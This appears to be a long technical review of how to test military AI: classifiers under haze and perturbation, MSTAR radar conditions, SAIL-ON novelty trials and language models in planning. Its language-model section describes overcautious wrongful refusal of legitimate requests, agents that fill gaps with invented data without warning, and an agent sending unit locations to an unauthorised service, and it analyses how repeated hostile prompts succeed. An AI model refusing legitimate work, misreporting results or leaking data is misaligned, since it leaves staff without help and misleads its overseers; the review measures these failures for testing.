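A limit measured for one disturbance may not hold when others are present. A classifier that separately tolerates haze at 3 km and a certain amount of blur may fail when both occur together, as they might on a drone in bad weather. Testing every combination of four disturbances at five levels each takes 625 tests. Testing every pair takes 150, which is more practical but can miss failures that occur only when three or more disturbances combine.

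For a detector, the tester can replace accuracy with recall at the operators' confidence threshold, or with average precision if a summary is enough.

### When resistance to small changes does harm

The latent-space tests by Buzhinsky and colleagues gave little evidence that training a model against small hostile perturbations also prepares it for changes in weather or place.

Such training can even make a model worse at detecting differences that matter. Suppose two images of a distant vehicle are identical except for a gun barrel, which covers 20 pixels and changes each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The l2 distance between the images is √(20 × 0.1²), or about 0.45, so the image halfway between them is about 0.22 from each. A model that is robust at a budget of 0.25 must give this halfway image the same label as each of the original images. It must therefore give the vehicle the same label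 with and without the barrel, and one of those labels is wrong.

A model cannot be both correct and robust on two images of different target types if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation budget. Training for a large budget pushes a model towards ignoring small features, such as the barrel of a self-propelled gun. The danger is greatest for small or distant targets, where the gun differs from a harmless tracked vehicle by only a few pixels. Before accepting a model trained this way, a tester should check pairs of similar types at the longest range the force will use.

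### Lincoln Laboratory's rules for test data

All these measures depend on the test images. Brown and colleagues set out rules for choosing them and divide the work between a developer, an evaluator and the operators. The developer uses training data to set the model's parameters and holds back some of it, typically 10–20%, as validation data to choose between versions. The evaluator then tests the finished model on data the developer has never seen. After deployment, the operators monitor how the model performs, and poor results lead to a new design and another evaluation.

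Splitting data at random into training and test sets often makes the test too easy. If a drone films ten vehicles and the developer splits the frames at random, almost every test frame has a near copy in the training data, taken a fraction of a second earlier, so a model that memorised the scenes would do well. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers hold out entire categories when they validate a model. For the drone footage, this could mean leaving all the frames from one flight, site or season out of the training data. To predict how a model would perform in Ukraine, a developer with images from several regions could leave out each region in turn and test the model on it.

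They also warn against several common errors:

- using all the available data for training because new data are expensive, which leaves nothing to test on
- giving the developer the test data and then using them again at the next milestone
- relying on a test set with many images but little variety
- cutting corners on test data to save money or time

Reusing test data can raise a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests them all on the same 400 images. By chance alone, the best one will score about 84%. If the developer delivers that version, the score overstates its accuracy by about four points. The evaluator can avoid this by using new test images each time, or by running the model without releasing the images or their labels.

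A test set also needs variety as well as size. With 10,000 desert images, a tester can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 0.6 percentage points, but cannot tell how accurate the model would be in snow. Brown and colleagues explain that a larger test set reduces the variance of the estimate, while a more varied one reduces its bias. They want developers to predict their own test results, since a large gap suggests that the model has fitted its training data too closely.

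For data that differ from the training data, they recommend plotting performance against a measure of the difference. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(c) × ln(p(c) ÷ q(c))

p(c) is the share of field data under condition c, q(c) is its share of the training data, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the training images are 90% desert and 10% snow and the field images are 10% desert and 90% snow, D is 0.1 × ln(1/9) + 0.9 × ln(9), or about 1.76. If the training data contain no snow, D is infinite. But D depends only on how common each condition is, so it would be just as large for the same change in the proportions of morning and afternoon images, which might not affect the model. Brown and colleagues therefore also allow distance measures that experts design for a particular task. They suggest that evaluators set lower accuracy requirements for data that are very different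 from the training data.

Evaluators are asked to report performance under both random and worst-case perturbations, even when an attack is unlikely, because the worst case may reveal a weakness that random noise doesn't.

### Radar and the MSTAR operating conditions

Radar can produce images at night and through cloud, so it avoids some of the problems that snow and haze cause for cameras, but its images are also sensitive to viewing conditions. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image. When it images a vehicle, metal edges and corners that reflect the signal back appear as bright points, and the area behind the vehicle that the signal can't reach appears as a shadow. Turning the vehicle slightly can move or remove the bright points.

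Much of the research uses images from the MSTAR programme, which DARPA and the US Air Force ran in the 1990s. Researchers divide its tests into standard and extended operating conditions. Under the usual standard conditions, developers train a classifier on images of ten vehicle types taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle), then test it on images of the same types at 15°. Extended conditions include a depression angle of 30°, other versions of the same vehicle, and differences in equipment such as added fuel drums.

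The effect of the angle on the shadow is easy to calculate. On flat ground,

shadow length = vehicle height ÷ tan(depression angle)

A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow 8.2 metres long at 17°, 9.3 metres at 15° and 4.3 metres at 30°. The standard test changes the shadow's length by only 14%, while the extended test almost halves it. A classifier that relies on the shadow's shape could do very well in the first test and badly in the second. Even the change to 30° is modest compared with the one in the Air Force experiment, from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one.

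The standard score and the score at 30° are not directly comparable. The usual test at 30° covers only four vehicle types, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time instead of 10%. To measure the effect of the angle, a tester should recalculate the standard score for those four types alone.

The background can also inflate a score. In MSTAR, the training and test images of a vehicle generally show it on the same ground. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the ground, which would not help it identify the same vehicle in another field. Testing at a different depression angle or on more images from the same site may not reveal this.

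A tester can check whether a classifier relies on the background by blanking out the vehicle and its shadow and classifying what remains. With ten equally common types, accuracy should fall to about 10%. If it stays at 60%, the classifier is identifying types from the background. The blanked area must have the same size and shape in every image, because an area that followed the vehicle's outline would reveal the type.

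A tester can paste the image of each vehicle onto the ground from another vehicle's site and measure the drop in accuracy. This is less realistic for radar than for photographs, because some radar echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so different ground would also change the bright points on the vehicle. The best test uses new images of the same vehicles at a site that doesn't appear in the training data.

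### When simulated weather predicts real weather

Flying the same sensor through snow, fog and darkness is expensive, so testers often add these effects to existing images by computer. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined how well this works for models that label every pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or car. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street images. The researchers tested them on images with simulated corruptions of medium severity and on ACDC, which contains real images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

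Models' average performance on the simulated corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on the real images. The correlation was even stronger when using each model's result on its worst corruption. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same comparison in almost the same words, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It also finds positive correlations for individual effects, such as between simulated and real snow. Both papers conclude that researchers do not need to collect real images of such conditions.

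A correlation between scores in simulated and real weather shows that the two tests rank models in a similar order, but the scores themselves can still differ. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in simulated fog and 30%, 40% and 50% in real fog. The correlation is perfect, yet a buyer who requires 60% would accept all three after the simulated test and none after the real one. Simulated weather is therefore better for choosing between models than for deciding whether a model is good enough.

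The evidence also covers only weather and light in street scenes. Adding snow to an image of a desert doesn't reproduce a Ukrainian field with unfamiliar tanks, and no filter can turn an oblique view of one missile into a vertical view of several. Testing such changes requires real images or a simulation of the whole scene, including the target and the sensor.

Simulated scenes can also supply training data. The Defense One article notes that researchers increasingly use artificial images because real ones of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce. But *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* found that models trained on generated images were significantly less robust to common corruptions. The researchers attribute this to the fact that real photographs already contain some noise and blur, while generated ones do not. In the table above, SynCLR matches ResNet50 on clean images but is four points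 worse in snow and 13 points worse with simulated noise. A force that fills gaps in its data with artificial images should therefore test the model on real, imperfect ones.

A few real flights can show how far to trust a simulation. A tester could film the same vehicles in real haze at visibilities of 5 km and 2 km, then compare the model's accuracy on that footage with its accuracy in simulated haze at the same visibilities. If the figures agree within their margins of error, the tester can use the simulation for visibilities between 2 km and 5 km. If the model does much worse in real haze, the tester should use the real figures and find out what the simulation omits.

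## Autonomous agents when the rules of their environment change

An autonomous agent, such as a program that flies a drone, chooses actions that determine what it encounters next, unlike the classifiers in the earlier sections, whose labels don't affect their next input. One wrong turn can take the drone over ground that resembles nothing in its training data, where it makes further errors.

Accuracy per decision is a poor measure of how well an agent performs a whole task. Suppose an agent makes the right decision 99% of the time and a mission takes 100 decisions. If errors are independent and any error destroys the aircraft, the agent will complete only about 37% of its missions. If it can correct each error at the next step, it may complete nearly all of them. Testers therefore usually score whole episodes, which are complete runs of a task, such as a mission or a game.

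An opponent can also defeat an agent without altering its data. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), an attacker trains opposing players to exploit the weaknesses of agents in simulated team games. The attack reduced the agents' performance to an average of 52% of its former level, and it still worked when the opposing players could not observe the agents at all. A perturbation budget in pixels or decibels can't measure such an attack, because the opponent changes only its own behaviour.

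### What counts as novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023, studied how agents cope with sudden changes. In SAIL-ON, novelty means a violation of a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world (Doctor, Task et al., 2023, *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*). This kind of distribution shift arrives without warning, and the agent has to adjust while it is working, whereas Project Maven's developers could collect new images and retrain their models.

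Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, give NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia as an example. Serbian air defences forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to locate. The researchers also describe a simulated mission called Scenario Zero, in which an agent flies a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition depot near two surface-to-air missile launchers. They use it to illustrate SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty:

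| What changes | Example in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|
| Objects | There are towns nearby that the jet must not fire on |
| Agents | The enemy's missiles have a longer range |
| Actions | A missile launcher can move |
| Relations | One of the jet's sensors breaks and sends no data |
| Interactions | One of the jet's sensors sends false data |
| Rules | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
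| Goals | A missile site stops defending the depot and hunts the jet |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears during the mission |

Lost satellite navigation would count as a novelty in relations, and false navigation signals as a novelty in interactions. Some novelties hardly matter. For example, if an agent's model of the world has a maximum missile range of 50 km, a missile that flies 51 km is technically novel but may not affect the mission. Other changes make the task easier, so a higher score after a change doesn't prove that the agent adapted.

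### How SAIL-ON tested agents

Developers who test their own agents can prepare for the changes they plan to introduce. To prevent this, DARPA had ten teams build agents and six other teams evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Introduction to open-world AI*. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, as well as image and activity recognition. Each trial followed the same steps:

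1. The agent performs a series of ordinary tasks. A baseline agent, which is good at the ordinary task but has no means of handling novelty, performs them too.
2. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluator changes something, and the change lasts for the rest of the trial.
3. The evaluator records both agents' scores, and when the agent under test first reports a change.
4. The evaluator resets the agent and starts another trial, often with the change at a different point.

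Holder and colleagues note that the secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. A military buyer who keeps test scenarios secret from suppliers would have the same difficulty defending its test results.

### False alarms and detection delay

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

false positive trials = trials with an alarm before the change ÷ all trials

correctly detected trials = trials with an alarm after the change and none before it ÷ all trials

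detection delay = average number of tasks between the change and the alarm, over correctly detected trials

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, showed why ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent detects change. They tested two agents on Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds to knock down structures. They made 18 different changes to the game and ran 50 trials of each, with 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. For one change, both agents correctly classified 93% of levels as ordinary or changed, but Agent A raised a false alarm in 16% of trials and Agent B in none. Because most levels come after the change, a false alarm a few levels early hardly lowers accuracy, yet it could make a force abandon a working plan.

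For another novelty, Agent B detected the change correctly in 96% of trials but took 28 levels on average to do so. It also raised a false alarm in 2% of trials, each of which had only about 15 ordinary levels. If the risk per level stayed constant, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary levels would be about 74%. For an agent that works for months between changes, the false alarm rate should be measured per hour or per mission, not per trial.

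The detection delay excludes trials in which the agent never noticed the change, so an agent that detects one change in ten immediately and misses the rest has a perfect delay. Papers also define the delay differently. Pinto and colleagues count only the tasks missed before the alarm, so the best possible delay is 0, while *NovPhy* (2023), another set of Angry Birds tests, includes the task in which the alarm occurs, so the best is 1. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) starts counting when the change first becomes observable. This is fairer to the agent, since a jet can't detect a longer missile range before anyone fires a missile. However, a commander also needs to know how long the plan was out of date.

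### Performance after the change

SAIL-ON's measures of adaptation compare the agent's scores with those of the baseline agent. In the form that Holder and colleagues give,

novelty reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

performance task improvement = agent's score after the change ÷ (agent's score after it + baseline's score after it)

Evaluators calculate both measures over all the tasks after the change and over the first 10% of those tasks. They also calculate the second measure over the last 10% to see how well the agent eventually performs.

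Suppose an agent and a baseline both complete 90% of their missions before a change and 45% just after it. Fifty episodes later, the agent completes 80%, while the baseline still completes 45%. The agent retains 0.45/0.90, or 50%, of its original performance just after the change and recovers to 0.80/0.90, or 89%, of it. Its final performance task improvement is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.45), or 0.64, and any value above 0.5 means that it beats the baseline. A supplier could also say that the agent regained 78% of its loss, since it recovered 35 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. Both 89% and 78% are correct measures of recovery, so a report should state which one it uses.

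The name "novelty reaction performance" also has two meanings. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's score by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier score, which gives 0.80/1.70, or 0.47, for the same agent. On that scale, an agent that matches the baseline's earlier performance scores 0.5 instead of 1. A reader who confused the two definitions would think that an agent with 89% of the baseline's earlier performance had only 47%.

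The Angry Birds results show why a comparison with the baseline after the change isn't enough. On the novelty with 93% accuracy, Agent B finished with a performance task improvement of 0.74, which means it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline. But its novelty reaction performance was 0.12 on Pinto and colleagues' scale, so it scored only about 14% of what the baseline had scored before the change. These conversions are approximate because the published figures are averages over trials. A force could reasonably prefer Agent B to the baseline and still decide to stop the mission. Agent A detected the same change correctly in 84% of trials but then scored nothing.

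### Losses before recovery

The figures of 50% and 89% in the worked example don't show how many missions failed in between. If the agent improves steadily over the fifty episodes, about 14 more missions fail than would have failed at its old success rate. If its success rate jumps to 0.80 after a single episode, about 5 more fail. If the rate stays at 0.45 until the last episode, about 22 more fail.

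Two agents with the same average can still differ in this way. In this invented example, Agents C and D both complete 90% of missions before a change, and each loses an aircraft whenever it fails a mission.

| After the change | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, missions 1–50 | 70% | 50% |
| Success rate, missions 51–100 | 70% | 90% |
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| First 10 missions, relative to former level | 78% | 56% |
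| Last 10 missions, relative to former level | 78% | 100% |
| Expected aircraft lost in missions 1–50 | 15 | 25 |

*NovPhy* measures adaptation by the area under the curve of success over time, which is the same for C and D. D looks better in a test that emphasises final performance. However, a force with only 20 aircraft would expect to run out after about 40 missions with D, before D recovers, compared with about 67 with C. In a game the agent always gets another turn, so its score after recovery is relevant only to a force that can withstand the losses from which the agent learns. A test report should therefore include the number of failures before recovery, and the trial should be repeated with a realistic limit on losses.

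### What agents achieved in Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results from an independent SAIL-ON evaluation. In each trial, an agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three fixed opponents, and the evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the rest. The paper labels the novelties CN, AN and RN, presumably for new classes, attributes and representations. These are some of the results:

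| Novelty | Detection | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent was the better player in ordinary games, but its win rate fell to 28.9% with the hard class novelty, little more than the 25% that four equal players would each get. A buyer who had chosen it for its score in ordinary games would have had the weaker player after that change.

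A higher detection rate did not mean more wins either. The agent detected more of the hard class novelties than the easy ones, yet won far fewer games with them. With the hard representation novelty, it detected only 32% of changes and still won more often than in ordinary games. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports a similar result for another Monopoly agent. In a blind test by the University of Southern California, that agent detected 73.8% of novelties with no false alarms, and its win rate did not always drop when it missed one.

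Holder and colleagues report that, across the whole programme, some agents coped with novelty without adapting because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed. They also report that the ability to describe a novelty did not significantly improve adaptation. A high detection rate therefore can't replace a performance score, although operators may still want to be warned when something changes.

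The difficulty labels are also unreliable. Agents won more often with the hard representation novelty than with the easy one, and Holder and colleagues say that nobody has a clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. If a supplier says that an agent passed the "hard" tests, the buyer should ask what changed and how much worse the baseline performed.

### Two military testbeds

Scenario Zero brings these tests closer to military use. In the original version, the agent doesn't recognise that the missiles' range has increased, and it keeps sending aircraft to be shot down. Chadwick and colleagues propose a mission score of 1 for destroying the depot without casualties, 0.5 for withdrawing safely and 0 for failure. An agent that always withdraws would average 0.5, as would one that destroys the depot half the time and loses its aircraft otherwise, so a commander would need separate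 figures for targets destroyed and aircraft lost.

The scoring also credits the agent with detecting the novelty whenever it wins or withdraws, but in the Monopoly results an agent could win without noticing the change. A tester should record the agent's alarms separately.

The missile ranges also need to be chosen carefully. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing them at random, with means of 50 km for easy, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard novelties. If the agent had trained against missiles with a range of 50 km, half of the "easy" draws would be shorter than that and would not make the task harder.

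Their paper describes the test design but reports no results for agents. At the time, they were starting with fixed values and planned to add random values and a more complex scenario. DARPA later required every SAIL-ON agent to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and one military domain, but Holder and colleagues give no scores from these tests.

The Hunting of the Plark is a naval game in which a patrol aircraft searches for a submarine. The company Montvieux developed it for a hackathon at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and describes it as a possible basis for research on the limits of generalisation, cooperation and deception in a defence setting. In 2021 the institute published tournament software for the game, *Reinforcement Learning Tournament*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. Neither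 Montvieux's description nor the tournament software includes results on how robust any agent was.

The game would suit a SAIL-ON trial. A tester could train an agent to fly the aircraft against one kind of submarine, then change the submarine's tactics or the range of the aircraft's sensors without warning, and count the submarines that escape before the agent recovers. A tournament alone would instead measure how the agent performs against whichever opponents enter. *SUB-PLAY* shows that an opponent trained against a particular agent can do much more harm, so a high tournament score is only an upper bound on performance against a determined enemy, just as accuracy under a weak attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under a stronger one.

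### From games to the field

Games allow far more trials than field tests. Pinto and colleagues' design required each agent to play roughly 100,000 levels, more missions than anyone could fly with a drone. If a drone completes eight of ten missions after a change, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. A test of that size can't distinguish an agent that has almost recovered from one that still fails half the time.

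But game scores depend on conditions that may not hold in the field:

- SAIL-ON agents could assume that each trial contained only one change and that it would last. Jamming can start and stop many times, so an agent also has to notice when normal conditions return.
- A game gives the agent an exact score after every attempt. After a real strike, it may take hours to establish whether the target was destroyed, and the agent can't learn from a result it doesn't have.
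- The opponents in the Monopoly tests followed fixed programs. A real enemy could watch the agent adapt and change tactics again.

Doctor and colleagues warn that moving from simulators to open-world conditions poses significant challenges for AI systems. Crowley, Long and colleagues (2026) write in *Pyquaticus* that work applying reinforcement learning to games in real maritime environments is still lacking, partly because few suitable simulators make it easy to transfer trained agents to hardware. They built their simulator to make that transfer easier. A game score is therefore useful for rejecting an agent that can't adapt even under easy conditions, but a good score doesn't establish how the agent would perform at sea.

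SAIL-ON's test protocol could transfer more readily than its scores. To test a drone's response to false navigation signals, for example, a tester could feed it simulated false positions at random times on a closed range and leave some flights undisturbed to count false alarms. The results should be in physical units. A detection delay of 30 seconds means a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres before it starts to correct its course. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies within that distance of the route.

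## Language models in military analysis and planning

A language model generates text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Military staff can use one to summarise intelligence reports, compare courses of action or draft orders. A model that can also use software tools, such as databases, can work as an agent and carry out a task in several steps. Most of the measures in the earlier sections rely on a single correct label, but a report can have many good summaries and an operation many sound plans. Testers therefore have to decide which answers count as equivalent before they can calculate a score.

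US forces already use these models on a large scale. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports the Pentagon's announcement on 31 August that Grok and ChatGPT would join Gemini on its generative AI portal.

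### What Mystic Depot must measure

In March 2026, the US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to test AI systems. The DIU brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. Their programme, Mystic Depot, consists of benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with scoring rules, and an "evaluation harness", which is the software that gives the tasks to a model, records what it does and calculates the scores. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness must work with any supplier's model, including on secret networks with no outside connection.

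The left column below lists what officials want the system to test. The published accounts of the notice contain no formulas, so the right column lists suggested measures for each item.

| Subject of the test | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Mission tasks | Share of tasks done correctly, compared with a fixed baseline |
| People alone, AI alone and both together | Accuracy, time and workload for each; how often people accept wrong answers |
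| Slow, interrupted or missing network connections | Task completion with and without the disturbance; errors without a warning |
| Hostile prompts | Attack success per attempt and over repeated attempts; wrongful refusal of legitimate requests |

Defense News correspondent Michael Peck quotes the notice as requiring evaluators to find out "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Testing the model alone wouldn't show this. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models, which anyone can download, to set baselines. The government can keep an unchanged copy of an open model for years, whereas a company may update or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers.

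Companies had until 24 March to respond. Under the Defense Innovation Unit's contracting procedure, *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), such a request need not lead to an award. Neither office appears to have announced an award by early October 2026.

Other agencies have started their own tests. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation platform that covers selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST keeps the test data from developers so that models can't learn the answers in training (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The National Security Agency has a key role in a separate, voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

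### Consistency across repetitions and rewordings

Two officers who ask the same question in different words should get compatible advice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as one dimension of reliability, alongside robustness, safety and predictability, which includes calibration. One measure of consistency is the chance that a model succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent,

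chance of k successes in a row = pᵏ

A model that completes a task 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of completing it eight times in a row. If a staff runs the same task every morning, the first failure will come on the tenth day on average.

For advice in free text, a tester can sort the answers by the action they recommend and calculate

decision agreement = pairs of answers that recommend the same action ÷ all pairs of answers

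Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times, recommending 15 times that a ship hold its position and five times that it open fire. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, 115 recommend the same action, so decision agreement is 61%. Twenty identical bad answers would score 100%, so the metric does not measure accuracy. The tester has to define the actions before reading the answers, and broad categories such as "respond militarily" would hide differences that matter to a commander.

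### Conflicting advice in a simulated crisis

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models on a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Companies have released several generations of models since, so the results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

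Each model received a description of the crisis and recommended a course of action to the US president in its own words. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers in each. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to its default of 1.0. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word.

To compare answers, they used BERTScore, which represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, then matches the words of one text with the most similar words in the other. On the scale they used, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts about 0. Their measure is

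inconsistency = average of (1 − BERTScore) over all 190 pairs of answers

To interpret this score, they altered answers to general questions and compared each altered version with the original. Replacing words with synonyms gave a mean inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

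All five models were more inconsistent than differences in wording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least. Inconsistency scores fell when the researchers added an incident in which a US ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The researchers suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses, in which case the score depends partly on how open the question is. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference for most models.

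Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced inconsistency in the four OpenAI models, but their answers still varied more than would be expected of texts with the same meaning. The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and gave these models 20 prompts that described the same crisis in different words. The answers still differed. GPT-4's varied less than its answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and the other three models' varied by about as much. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that two officers who word the same question differently will get the same advice.

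The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that rewording can cause more inconsistency than temperature for most of the models. The detailed results support this only for temperatures below 0.2, unless the prompts also change the countries in the crisis or the model's role. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such changes might justify different advice.

The score also mixes differences in wording with differences in decisions. Two GPT-4 answers both recommend going to the United Nations and strengthening the same naval task force, but one also withdraws a damaged destroyer, while the other authorises flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia vessels. This pair scores 0.73, about twice the average for texts whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed. But two orders that differ only in the word "not" could score low. Decision agreement is the better measure for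 testing whether a model would recommend opening fire, and BERTScore is a quick way to find answers worth reading.

More recent work covers newer models but not this kind of crisis. Princeton University researchers studied 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, using twelve reliability metrics. They submitted the findings in response to a draft on benchmark testing, which NIST had opened for comment until the end of March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. They describe the findings as preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their performance in use. A force would have to repeat the crisis test with a current model to learn how consistently that model advises on the force's own plans.

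### Attacks that an opponent can repeat

A hostile prompt is text written to make a model break its rules or mislead its user. An opponent with no access to the user's computer can hide one in a document or web page that the model will read. Opponents can easily make many attempts, so a model may be poorly protected even if its attack success rate looks low.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

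1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a success rate of 2% per attempt, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The 87% depends on independence. Suppose a tester tries many hostile prompts, repeats each one 100 times, and finds that 2% of all attempts succeed. That average could come from very different patterns:

| Pattern behind the 2% average | Share of prompts that succeed at least once in 100 attempts |
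|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 87% |
| One prompt in ten works 20% of the time, the others never | 10% |
| One prompt in fifty always works, the others never | 2% |

In the last pattern, repeating a failed prompt never works. But an opponent who sends 100 different prompts chosen at random again has an 87% chance of succeeding, and one who already knows a prompt that works needs only one attempt. The tester should therefore report both how many different prompts were tried and how often each was repeated.

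Attempts can depend on each other in other ways. At a temperature of 0, the same prompt should normally produce the same answer, so repeating it adds little. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts, raising the chance of success above 87%. A defender who blocks an account after ten attempts reduces that chance to 18%, provided that the attacker can't open another account. If thousands of staff use the same model, a prompt that works in one person's session may work in many others.

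Testing for such small probabilities takes many attempts. At a true success rate of 2%, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 13% chance of seeing no successes. To show with 95% confidence that an opponent has less than a 10% chance of success over 100 independent attempts, the tester needs about 2,800 attempts without a success. As with attacks on image classifiers, this result would apply only to the kind of attack tested.

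Standard guidance for these tests is still incomplete. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations but excludes red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also warns that testing agents raises further questions of method, such as how reliable the agent is and how the tester sets up the software around it.

### Wrongful refusal

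A model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Testers should therefore report a second rate:

wrongful refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests

In this invented example, two versions of a model each receive 1,000 hostile and 1,000 legitimate requests:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile requests that succeed | 40 | 5 |
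| Attack success rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 10 | 200 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 1% | 20% |

Version B is safer against these attacks but refuses a fifth of its users' legitimate requests. Military staff have ordinary reasons to ask about explosives, casualties and enemy weapons, so a test that uses general harmless questions may understate how often a model refuses their requests. The legitimate requests in the test should come from the work of the staff who will use the model.

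Refusals can also inflate accuracy. If version B answers 800 of the 1,000 legitimate requests and gets 760 right, it is correct in 95% of its answers but correctly answers only 76% of the requests. The lower figure matters more to an officer who has to finish the work without the model's help. A refusal still does less damage than a confident error, so testers should count the two separately.

### Completing tasks on a failing network

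Mystic Depot's harness must simulate networks that an enemy blocks or that work only intermittently. An agent on such a network might lose its connection to a database halfway through a task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists tool failures among the disturbances that a robustness test should include, along with rewordings and changes to formats and database structure.

A tester can apply Ben Braiek and Khomh's robustness score here, using completed tasks instead of correct labels. In this invented example, two agents have the same ratio but fail differently:

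| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a normal network | 90% | 84% |
| Correct on a degraded network | 60% | 56% |
| Share of normal performance retained | 67% | 67% |
| Stops and reports the problem on a degraded network | 10% | 40% |
| Gives a wrong result without warning on a degraded network | 30% | 4% |

Agent A completes slightly more tasks in both conditions, but when it can't reach its database, it often fills the gaps with outdated or invented information. A planner who can't check the results would probably prefer Agent B. A test that counted every finished report as a completed task would give A 90% and B 60% on the degraded network, and would reward the most harmful behaviour.

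*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only the result. For example, an agent might deliver a correct supply plan after sending unit locations to an unauthorised service. The paper also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so the average harm per failure in a small test may miss the worst ones. It warns that rankings of agents depend on the mix of tasks and on the judge that scores them. Testers who use another language model as the judge should have people score a sample of the same results.

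### People who accept wrong answers

A person who checks a model's answers can correct its mistakes, but can also accept them or reject good advice. Two rates describe this:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers that the user accepts ÷ wrong answers shown to the user

under-reliance rate = right answers that the user rejects ÷ right answers shown to the user

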